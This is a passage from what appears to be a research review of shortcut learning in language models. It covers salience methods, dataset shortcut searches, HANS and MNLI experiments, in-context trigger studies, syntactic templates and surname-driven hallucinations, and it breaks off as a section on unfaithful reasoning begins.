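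The researchers describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole input. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the name can't depend on any later word. But the attention heads that affect the answer act at the end of the prompt, where the rest of the review is also available. The push towards a label therefore forms early, but the model can still give a different label as its final answer.

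Based on these findings, they developed a salience method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label, then gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ A_i · LD(x_i W).

The sum runs over the selected heads. A_i is the attention a head gives to token i from the end of the prompt, x_i is the vector for that token, and W is the matrix the head applies to it. LD is the difference between the two label scores that the resulting vector would produce. A token therefore scores highly if it carries information about a label and the head passes that information on.

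HTA separated planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME and better than integrated gradients. Its scores for the two kinds of name were also further apart than LIME's, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

Switching off the heads that HTA selected cut the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. This shows that the heads help cause the drop and that the model can classify ordinary reviews without them. It doesn't show that the same heads would handle a shortcut based on order.

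Film ratings give a small hint that GPT-2 may use context. In "4/10", HTA gave a higher score to "10" than to "4", which would make sense if GPT-2 combines the two numbers when it reaches the second. That would be the kind of context-dependent rule Bastings and colleagues had in mind. But it would also be a problem for HTA, which might attribute a shortcut based on two distant tokens mostly to the second. The researchers themselves warn that a model could store what it has learned from a whole sentence at the final full stop, and HTA would then wrongly point to the punctuation mark.

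### An experiment with all four combinations

To find out whether order matters because the shortcut uses it or because the task needs it, an experiment would have to vary the two separately. Two tasks could use the same sentences, such as "The chef thanked the waiter" and "The waiter blamed the chef", with many different verbs to prevent memorisation. In one task, the label would depend on whether the verb is friendly, which a model can tell without word order. In the other, it would depend on whether the chef or the waiter acts, so the model needs word order.

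Each sentence would also contain two made-up tokens at random positions:

| Shortcut | Tokens that suggest label 0 | Tokens that suggest label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores order | #0 and #0 | #1 and #1 |
| Uses order | #0, then #1 | #1, then #0 |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, the tokens would indicate the correct label in 9,000 and the wrong one in 1,000, so both shortcuts would have a predictivity of .9. The target would always indicate the correct label. In the ordered version, every sentence contains the same two tokens, so the presence of either token would not help predict the label. In the test set, the tokens would always indicate the wrong label, so a model that used the target would score 100% and one that used the shortcut would score 0%.

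If shortcuts do more harm because they use order, the shortcut that uses order should cause more errors in both tasks. If the harm depends on whether the task needs order, both shortcuts should cause more errors when the label depends on who acts. Under the ease-of-learning account, errors should be most common when the shortcut ignores order and the task needs it, and least common when the shortcut uses order and the task doesn't need it.

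A further step would separate the effect of order from that of ease of learning. The researchers would measure the MDL of each shortcut on its own, then replace #0 and #1 in the order-free version with two large groups of made-up tokens. Enlarging these groups would make the shortcut harder to learn without changing its predictivity, so the researchers could add tokens until its MDL matched that of the ordered pair. Any remaining difference in errors within the same task would be evidence that order itself matters.

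## Which properties do shortcuts in real datasets have?

Researchers have to search for natural shortcuts to find out whether context and order are representative of real datasets, either because shortcuts that use them are common or because those shortcuts cause many errors.

### Learning a grammar from a dataset

*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) presents a way to search for shortcuts, both single words and larger patterns, without specifying them in advance. The researchers described each dataset with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that build a sentence by splitting symbols into smaller ones until only words remain. One rule might split a sentence into a subject and a verb phrase, and another might turn a symbol into "dog". Each rule has a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to make the dataset's sentences as likely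 as possible. The grammar has 96 symbols. The researchers didn't assign meanings to them or use the dataset's labels at this stage.

For tasks with two sentences, a single tree generates both. Each leaf is a pair of words, such as man/woman, or a word paired with nothing if only one sentence contains it.

The program then finds the most likely tree for every training example and collects the subtrees, each of which covers a word or phrase. It ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much the presence or absence of a subtree tells us about the label:

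I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

Z is 1 if the example contains the subtree and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the label, and the sum is over all combinations of their values. Finally, the program groups high-ranking subtrees that have the same root symbol and most common label.

This measure increases with both a pattern's frequency and its reliability. Friedman and colleagues used about 65,000 training pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of each label. In 1,235 of them, the hypothesis replaces the subject with its opposite, as in man/woman, and 91% of these pairs are contradictions. In another 15,436, the hypothesis has "the" where the premise has "a" or nothing, and 39% are contradictions. If the remaining pairs for each pattern are split equally between the other two labels, the first pattern provides about 0.02 bits of information per example and the second about 0.003, so the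 rarer pattern is about six times as informative.

In SNLI, examples that add an adjective are usually labelled neutral. Other SNLI patterns match crowd-worker habits that Gururangan and colleagues had described, such as using more general words for entailments. In QQP, a dataset of question pairs, the program found word overlap and some surprisingly frequent topics, such as New Year's resolutions.

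In IMDb, many of the top patterns express an opinion. Phrases such as "so bad" and "waste your time" occur in about 7,000 reviews, 78% of them negative. Ratings, the clearest natural case for context, are much more reliable (97% for low ratings and 99% for high ones) but occur in only about 900 reviews, even though the program grouped "highly recommended" with the high ratings. Running times such as "90 minutes" occur in about 1,400 reviews, 77% of them negative.

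### Words, word pairs and grammatical roles

Friedman and colleagues then simplified their patterns to see how much the grammar contributed. The full man/woman pattern requires the two words to have matching roles in the two sentences. The word-pair version requires only that "man" appear anywhere in the first sentence and "woman" anywhere in the second. The simplest version requires only that "woman" appear in the second sentence.

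In the table, supporting examples have the label that usually goes with the full pattern, and counterexamples have a different one. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy on each group.

| Pattern | Version | Training examples | Share with the usual label | Supporting examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by its opposite (SNLI) | Grammar | 1,235 | 91% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
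| | Word pair | 3,299 | 66% | 95.5% | 81.1% |
| | Second sentence only | 28,372 | 36% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Verb replaced by its opposite (SNLI) | Grammar | 695 | 93% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| | Word pair | 1,322 | 84% | 97.8% | 68.2% |
| | Second sentence only | 13,292 | 46% | 93.1% | 82.6% |
| "There is" added (SNLI) | Grammar | 1,725 | 63% | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| | Word pair | 2,794 | 60% | 96.7% | 73.9% |
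| | Second sentence only | 3,150 | 57% | 96.4% | 74.2% |
| Same discussion topic (QQP) | Grammar | 2,179 | 83% | 98.4% | 56.9% |
| | Word pair | 2,690 | 82% | 98.3% | 58.1% |
| | Second sentence only | 3,854 | 75% | 98.2% | 68.3% |

Simpler versions of a shortcut cover more examples but usually separate the labels less well and track BERT's errors less closely. When the hypothesis contains a word such as "woman", 36% of pairs are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Requiring the opposite word in the premise adds context and raises the share to 66%. Also requiring matching roles adds grammatical structure, which depends partly on word order, and raises the share to 91%.

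The other two patterns show much less benefit. For "there is", the word pair even tracks BERT's errors slightly better than the grammar does. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grammatical alignment matters little for recognising paraphrases in QQP.

The comparison also favours combinations, because it starts with patterns that the grammar search ranked highly and then removes information from them. A search that started with single words would have found stronger single-word shortcuts, such as "sleeping", which Poliak and colleagues had linked to contradictions. The table therefore shows that a word-by-word search misses some strong shortcuts, but it doesn't show that single-word shortcuts are weak. Some of the accuracies come from very few examples. The training set has only 50 counterexamples for the verb pattern, and the validation set is about a quarter of its size.

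Friedman and colleagues tested whether BERT relied on these patterns by editing SNLI examples so that a pattern was present but pointed to the wrong label. In one pair, the premise was "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and the hypothesis was "The dogs are playing with a ball". Adding "white" before "ball" creates the black/white pattern but no contradiction, because the two colours describe different things. In 71% of such cases where BERT had originally got the pair right, it answered "contradiction" for at least one edited version.

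BERT apparently responds to the two adjectives regardless of which nouns they describe. This natural shortcut is closer to Bastings and colleagues' token-in-context design than film ratings are, since the two words don't have to be next to each other. A control with no "black" in the premise would show whether BERT's prediction depends on both words or on "white" alone.

### How many errors the patterns account for

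The same figures give a rough estimate of how many errors these patterns cause. If BERT did as well on a pattern's counterexamples as on its supporting examples, the number of errors would fall by the number of counterexamples multiplied by the gap in accuracy. For the pattern in which a general phrase replaces the subject ("a man" becomes "a person"), this is 4,894 × 0.122, or about 600 errors per 65,000 examples. For the pattern in which the subject is replaced by its opposite, it is 108 × 0.354, or about 40.

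The 12 SNLI patterns that Friedman and colleagues tested add up to about 2,100 errors. BERT's overall accuracy on this data is about 85%, or about 10,000 errors per 65,000 examples, so the patterns would account for roughly a fifth of them. This estimate counts some errors twice because the patterns overlap, and the counterexamples may be harder for other reasons. But it also leaves out every shortcut outside the 12.

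The most reliable patterns contribute very little to this total. Replacing the subject or verb with its opposite accounts for about 60 of the 2,100 errors, because such pairs are almost always contradictions. Nearly two thirds come from three common but weak patterns: the general subject phrase, the added "the" and added function words. If the data changed so that man/woman pairs were usually neutral, this ranking could reverse, so the most harmful property in the original dataset may not be the most harmful one out of distribution. Friedman and colleagues leave generalisation to other domains for future work, so their results can't show how much of an out-of-distribution drop these patterns explain.

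### Searches that start from trained models

Other researchers start with a trained model and look for the tokens it relies on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) do this in three steps in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. They first use BERT's attention scores to find the words that matter most to its predictions. They then compare datasets, since "good" should matter in any set of reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. This step also flags "delicious", which is specific to restaurants but still expresses an opinion. So in the third step they replace each remaining word with synonyms and treat it as spurious if accuracy changes a lot.

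Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a kitchen-product review changed a model's prediction from negative to positive, and replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in another review changed a prediction from positive to negative. These examples suggest that the models had learned something about the original words, but such edits can produce odd text, such as "keep loaf I made fresh", which may affect the prediction in other ways.

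Wang and colleagues looked mostly at single words. They point out that one could score a phrase by adding up its words' attention scores, but a sum can't show whether two words matter only in combination. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* also scores tokens individually. The lists of shortcuts these methods produce are therefore poor evidence that natural shortcuts rarely depend on context.

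Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, report how many predictions involve such words. They tested five models on eight classification datasets with a method that Du, Manjunatha and others had published in 2021. It finds the three tokens that contribute most to a prediction according to integrated gradients, then checks whether they are among the top 5% of tokens for the predicted label by local mutual information:

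LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

By this definition, between 51% and 97% of predictions used a shortcut. The lowest figure was for ALBERT on CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and the highest was for BERT on TREC, where models classify questions by type. On SST-2, the figure ranged from 84% to 89% across models.

These percentages don't measure how often models use spurious features. The method counts "awesome" as a shortcut in "This is awesome!", although the word is good evidence of a positive opinion. The formula also favours frequent words. Suppose two labels are equally common, and one word occurs 10,000 times, 60% of them with one label, while another occurs 100 times, 95% of them with that label. The first word scores about 18 times as high as the second. A slight imbalance can therefore put a very common word in the top 5%.

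Bihani and Rayz call a prediction lexicon-cued if at least one of the shortcut tokens is a content word, and grammar-cued if all of them are function words or punctuation marks. Lexicon-cued predictions were more common on AG News (news topics) and SST-2, and grammar-cued ones were more common on two sets of tweets labelled for hate speech and irony. The grammar-cued category doesn't depend on how words combine. It includes predictions based on a single token, such as an exclamation mark that predicts a positive label, so this division can't show whether models use context or order.

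*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that does include word order. The search lists every pattern of one or two words, with their parts of speech and the distance between them, and keeps the patterns that cover enough examples and usually occur with one label. In SpaCE2021, a Chinese dataset about spatial descriptions, five patterns covered at least 100 examples and had the same label at least 75% of the time. One was a noun followed by "left", which occurred in 143 examples and had the same label in 87% of them.

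In CoLA, only two patterns covered at least 50 sentences and had the same label 90% of the time. One was a determiner followed by any word and then "will", as in "The men will all leave". This resembles an ordered-pair shortcut, but it may be a coincidence. About 70% of CoLA sentences are acceptable, so a pattern that covers 50 of them has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of reaching 90% by luck. Among 3,000 such patterns, about two would reach it by luck.

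### A hundred models trained on the same data

A shortcut in the data may not fully explain why a model fails. BERT's errors on HANS have at least three possible explanations. The training data may contain too few examples that contradict the overlap rule. The pre-trained model may lack the grammatical knowledge that the task requires. Or several rules may fit the training data about equally well, so that chance determines which one a model learns.

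McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the role of chance by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. Only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier differed between runs. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS examples where the lexical overlap rule is wrong, they scored between 5% and 55%. These are the results for the five types of sentence in that part of HANS:

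| Type | Example (not an entailment) | Same word order? | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | No | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | No | 9% | 67% | 33% |
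| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | No | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Yes | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The spurious feature was equally predictive in every run, and every run started from the same pre-trained weights. Properties of the feature therefore can't explain why one run scored 0% on swapped subjects and another scored 66%. They may still explain why the average was so low.

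The runs also provide evidence on word order, which McCoy and colleagues do not discuss. The third column, which is not part of their results, shows whether the words of the hypothesis appear in the same order as in the premise. The passive is the only type that keeps the order, and every model failed on it. The subsequence and constituent parts of HANS also keep the order, and mean accuracy on them was 5% and 13% respectively. Many models may therefore have learned that a premise entails any hypothesis with the same words in the same order. The models did better on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which also keep the order. They correctly rejected "The senators ran" 41% of the time, perhaps because of the word "unless". Passives may also be hard for BERT for unrelated reasons.

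Variation between runs weakens many older comparisons. The standard deviation on the lexical overlap examples was 12 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. If one training method beats another by 20 points and each was run once, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 16% in the original HANS study was one standard deviation below the mean of 28%.

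McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many different solutions that fit the data about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites supporting later work by Juneja and others, who divided the 100 models into those that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed badly. They found that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights where the training loss is low. This suggests that the groups learned different rules, rather than the same rule with different amounts of noise.

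### Adding a few hundred examples

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to determine whether BERT lacks knowledge of grammar or has the knowledge but hasn't seen enough evidence that NLI requires it. If BERT has the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. If BERT lacks it, it should need many examples of each construction.

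"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) took sentences from MNLI and paired each with a copy that swapped its subject and object. For example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The paper added these pairs to MNLI with the label "neutral" and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each number of added pairs. With 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT was right on all the HANS examples that swap subject and object. With 1,215 pairs, average accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS lexical overlap examples where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, and accuracy on MNLI didn't change.

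The improvement extended to constructions that were absent from the added pairs. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already encoded much of the grammatical information it needed, but that too little of MNLI required using it.

Passives were again an exception. Accuracy on them reached only 13% with the swapped pairs, and 1% when the researchers added 1,215 passive pairs instead. Min and colleagues think BERT may actually lack the knowledge needed to handle passives.

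BERT could have learned from the swapped pairs to answer "not entailment" whenever the hypothesis changes the order of the premise's words. This simpler rule would explain much of the pattern, because it works for swapped subjects, prepositional phrases and relative clauses, but not for passives. It would also explain why accuracy improved much less on the subsequence examples, which keep the original order. It doesn't explain why accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on one subsequence type, in which "The managers heard the secretary resigned" doesn't entail "The managers heard the secretary". A good test would be passives that change the word order but preserve the meaning, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". If accuracy on these fell sharply after the swapped pairs were added, BERT would have replaced one shortcut with another based on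 word order.

### Removing the counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) suspected that pre-trained models do better on HANS because they can learn from the few examples in MNLI that contradict the overlap rule. They found 727 such examples and tested the idea by removing them. The HANS paper had reported only 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.

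They ranked MNLI's non-entailments by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest-overlap pairs. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, so most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap. Models apparently learn from these weaker counterexamples too.

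Learning from rare examples also takes longer. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Researchers often stop training when MNLI accuracy stops improving, so their models may appear more dependent on word overlap than they would after further training.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also tested models trained on QQP with PAWS, a challenge set in which two questions use the same words but mean different things. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" QQP contains 247 counterexamples of this kind, but pre-training helped much less:

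| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complex grammar. HANS also uses only a small number of templates.

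This fits Marty and colleagues' compression account, in which a model needs more evidence to adopt a rule that is harder to describe. Both challenge sets target word overlap, so the type of shortcut cannot explain the difference in results. The obvious candidate explanations are the number of counterexamples and the difficulty of the correct rule.

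## Do the same properties matter in large language models?

Most of the evidence on context, order and the rival properties comes from classifiers fine-tuned on one labelled dataset. People usually use a large language model without fine-tuning it for the task. They describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model writes an answer. A property that explains BERT's failures may not explain those of a prompted model, because the prompted model is exposed to spurious features in a different way.

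### Shortcuts from the prompt and shortcuts from training

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

Song and colleagues call shortcuts that a model learns from examples in the prompt "acquired" and those it learns in training "instinctive". For example, a model with an instinctive shortcut may read "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and report that Gates is the founder of Microsoft, even though nothing in the prompt taught it that answer. In this sentence, Gates is only a visitor.

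How much an experiment can control depends on whether the shortcut comes from the prompt or the pretraining data. Researchers who write the prompt know exactly how well each feature predicts the label in it, but they rarely know this for the trillions of tokens in the pretraining data.

### Words and sentences planted in a prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples and added a trigger, such as a common word, to every example with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, so a model that relied on it would answer wrongly. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test texts and how many percentage points it dropped on texts with a misleading trigger. SST2 contains film reviews and CR product reviews.

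| Model | SST2 accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence | CR accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 8.6 | 49.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

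For every OPT model, the neutral sentence "This is a shortcut." did more harm than the single word. Each word of the sentence predicts the label just as well as the whole sentence, so this result isn't evidence that context or order matters. The amount of text seems a better explanation. Repeating a single trigger word up to eight times also increased the drop, although repetition doesn't change how well the word predicts the label. This fits the view that shortcuts do more harm when they are easier to pick up.

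Triggers did the most harm at the end of a text and the least at random positions. The kind of trigger mattered less, as letters, symbols, common words and rare words mostly had similar effects. Rewriting texts in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also lowered accuracy. None of the triggers depended on a second token or on word order.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. Among the OPT models, OPT-13B had the largest performance drops on SST2, but the smallest drop on CR when the trigger was a sentence. When the task was to find a director's name or a departure date in a text, performance mostly dropped less for the larger OPT models than for the smaller ones. GPT-2 and OPT are also old, and the largest model tested has 13 billion parameters.

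### When the examples fit two features

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which of two features a model uses when both fit the prompt's labels perfectly. They showed GPT-3 16 examples, labelled only 0 or 1. In one prompt, every positive text was a film review and every negative text was a restaurant review, so the label could mean either sentiment or topic. The test texts, such as positive restaurant reviews, separated the two features.

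The tests used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. On reviews, both models followed sentiment much more often than features such as length or the word "food". On NLI, the two models differed. The first two columns of figures show how often each model followed the listed feature instead of entailment, where 50% means it followed both equally often.

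| Feature competing with entailment | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, half the examples contradict entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% | 85.4% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Length of hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation word in hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% |

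Every feature in the first two columns is equally predictive within the prompt, so predictivity can't explain the differences there. The base model preferred genre by a wide margin, then overlap, and it chose entailment over negation words. Genre affects the vocabulary of the whole text, while negation may be a single word, which again suggests the amount of text matters. Length doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is also a property of a whole sentence.

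The last column is more surprising because text-davinci-002 still followed entailment about 65% of the time when the alternative was negation. In that column's prompts, the listed feature matched the label in all 16 examples, while entailment matched it in only eight, which is chance. The model's training outweighed the evidence in the prompt. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks, in which case the model may have recognised NLI rather than learned the task from the examples.

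A persistent preference for entailment is useful when entailment is the task, but it would cause errors if a user wanted the model to detect negation. Whether it counts as shortcut learning therefore depends on what the user wants.

### Which types of shortcut hurt most

Yuan and colleagues compared six types of shortcut without planting any correlation in the prompt. Their Shortcut Suite therefore mainly tests what models bring from training. Three of its sets come from HANS. The other three alter MNLI pairs in ways that should leave the answer unchanged:

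- For negation, the researchers added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- For position, they repeated a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- For style, they rewrote the premise in the English of the Bible.

The table gives accuracy when the prompt contained no examples and didn't ask for reasoning. The HANS columns cover only pairs where the suspected rule is wrong.

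| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
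| Llama2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

The constituent rule gave the lowest accuracy for five of the eight models, and negation gave the lowest for the other three (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B). This ranking is rough because HANS has two labels and the other sets have three, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

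Negation words may also affect accuracy less than the ranking suggests. The phrases in the position set contain no negation, but for seven of the eight models, accuracy on that set was within 3.5 points of accuracy on the negation set. Where accuracy fell on the negation set, most of the drop could therefore come from adding an odd, irrelevant phrase. GPT-4 is the exception, with a gap of 13 points. It also answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set, as expected if it linked negation words with that label.

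The HANS results hint that word order may matter. Most pairs in the overlap set rearrange the words of the premise, while the subsequence and constituent sets keep them in an unbroken run. GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Mistral-7B nearly always rejected the overlap pairs and did much worse on the other two sets, as did many of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. GPT-4 can't have used the rule "same words, same order", because the overlap set includes passives, which keep the order, and it got every pair right. It might have relied on unbroken runs of words, or it might have found the constructions in the other two sets harder.

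Examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo three ordinary MNLI examples, its accuracy on the constituent pairs in the table fell from 40.2% to 9.3%. But its accuracy on pairs where the constituent rule is right rose from 67.5% to 96.7%, so the average hardly changed. The model answered "entailment" more often but was no worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

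Gains from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, need the same check. With this prompting, Llama3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on misleading constituent pairs but fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on the other constituent pairs. Its average accuracy still rose from 47.5% to about 60%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on misleading constituent pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on subsequences.

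The newest models in this comparison, the Llama 3 series, date from 2024. The ranking may not hold for later models, especially those trained to reason before answering.

### Grammatical templates

A more recent experiment, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing order. It tested whether a model learns to associate a syntactic template with a subject domain and then relies on the template instead of the meaning. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun.

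They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template. Facts about countries, for instance, used sentences like "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The researchers then tested the models with the usual template and with one from another domain. They also changed the wording in several ways:

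| Wording | 1B, usual domain | 1B, other domain | 7B, usual domain | 7B, other domain | 13B, usual domain | 13B, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | .93 | .42 | .92 | .51 | .94 | .40 |
| Synonyms, same template | .91 | .40 | .91 | .43 | .93 | .42 |
| Antonyms, same template | .90 | .41 | .90 | .49 | .93 | .56 |
| Random words, same template | .24 | .25 | .22 | .27 | .13 | .24 |
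| Paraphrase, new template | .53 | .44 | .75 | .63 | .84 | .50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy in the usual domain, but using a template from another domain roughly halved accuracy. The models had learned to associate sentence patterns with kinds of answer. Larger models handled paraphrases better in the usual domain, but did not handle templates from other domains any better.

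However, the sequence of parts of speech wasn't enough. Random words with the same parts of speech cut accuracy to .24 or less in the usual domain. The models therefore needed some of the original wording, or at least a sentence that made sense. None of these five conditions shuffles the words of a template, which would help to separate the effect of its vocabulary from that of its word order.

It is also debatable whether the template was a spurious feature. Shaib and colleagues made the sentences vague so that the wording wouldn't reveal the domain, so the template was one of the few clues to whether the answer should be a country, a genre or an employer. A model that had learned to use this clue would naturally give a different kind of answer when the template changed.

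The researchers looked for the effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. On tweets labelled for sentiment, OLMo-2-7B scored .85 with synonyms in the usual template and .48 with a template from elsewhere. On an NLI task, its score fell from .61 to .46. The change of template made little difference to Llama 4 Maverick on the NLI task, where it scored .84 with the usual template and .81 with the other.

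Maverick's results on the tweets were erratic. It scored .33 with synonyms in both settings, and it did better on paraphrases in the other domain. All eight of its scores on this task are multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests they come from very few cases. Shaib and colleagues also report signs of the effect in GPT-4o, but they didn't have the original training data, so they had to infer from performance which templates the model had associated with which task.

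### Surnames and confident guesses

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a correlation while keeping everything else the same. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and linked surnames to particular values. With probability ρ, a person's attribute followed from the surname. Otherwise, the researchers drew it at random from all K possible values, so the surname pointed to the right value with probability

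ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

With 100 possible cities and ρ = 0.9, this is 90.1%. They trained models like GPT-2, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on texts about half of these people. They also continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on such texts.

The experiments tested whether standard methods could still detect hallucinations, which are false or invented answers that a model presents as fact. Some methods measured the model's uncertainty, and one trained a linear probe on its internal representations. Several worked well when surnames carried no information, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ increased, and the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data. Larger models had the same problems.

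We can't always tell from a model's confidence whether it remembers an answer or is guessing. Suppose that 90% of people named Petrov were born in Moscow, and someone asks the model about a Petrov it has never read about. Even a perfectly calibrated model should give "Moscow" a probability of about 90%, and it may be about as sure of a birthplace it remembers.

This is good evidence that predictivity matters, because only ρ changed. It can't show whether form also matters, because the cue was always a surname, which works much like a single-token shortcut.

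Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They couldn't measure ρ in these models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. For each question, they divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer by the number that mention either. If 200 articles mention the question's entities, 300 mention the answer and 100 mention both, the result is 100/400 = .25.

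The models were more confident and more consistent when this co-occurrence figure was high. In the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, hallucinations also became harder to detect. But names often occur together for good reasons, as Paris and France do, so a high figure may only mean that the subject is familiar. The evidence on GPT-5 is therefore only a correlation between confidence and co-occurrence. GPT-5 is the newest commercial model in any of these experiments, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

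### Skipped steps in modular arithmetic

Step-by-step reasoning may not prevent shortcuts if a model ignores its own steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with very small Transformers of three layers, trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer:

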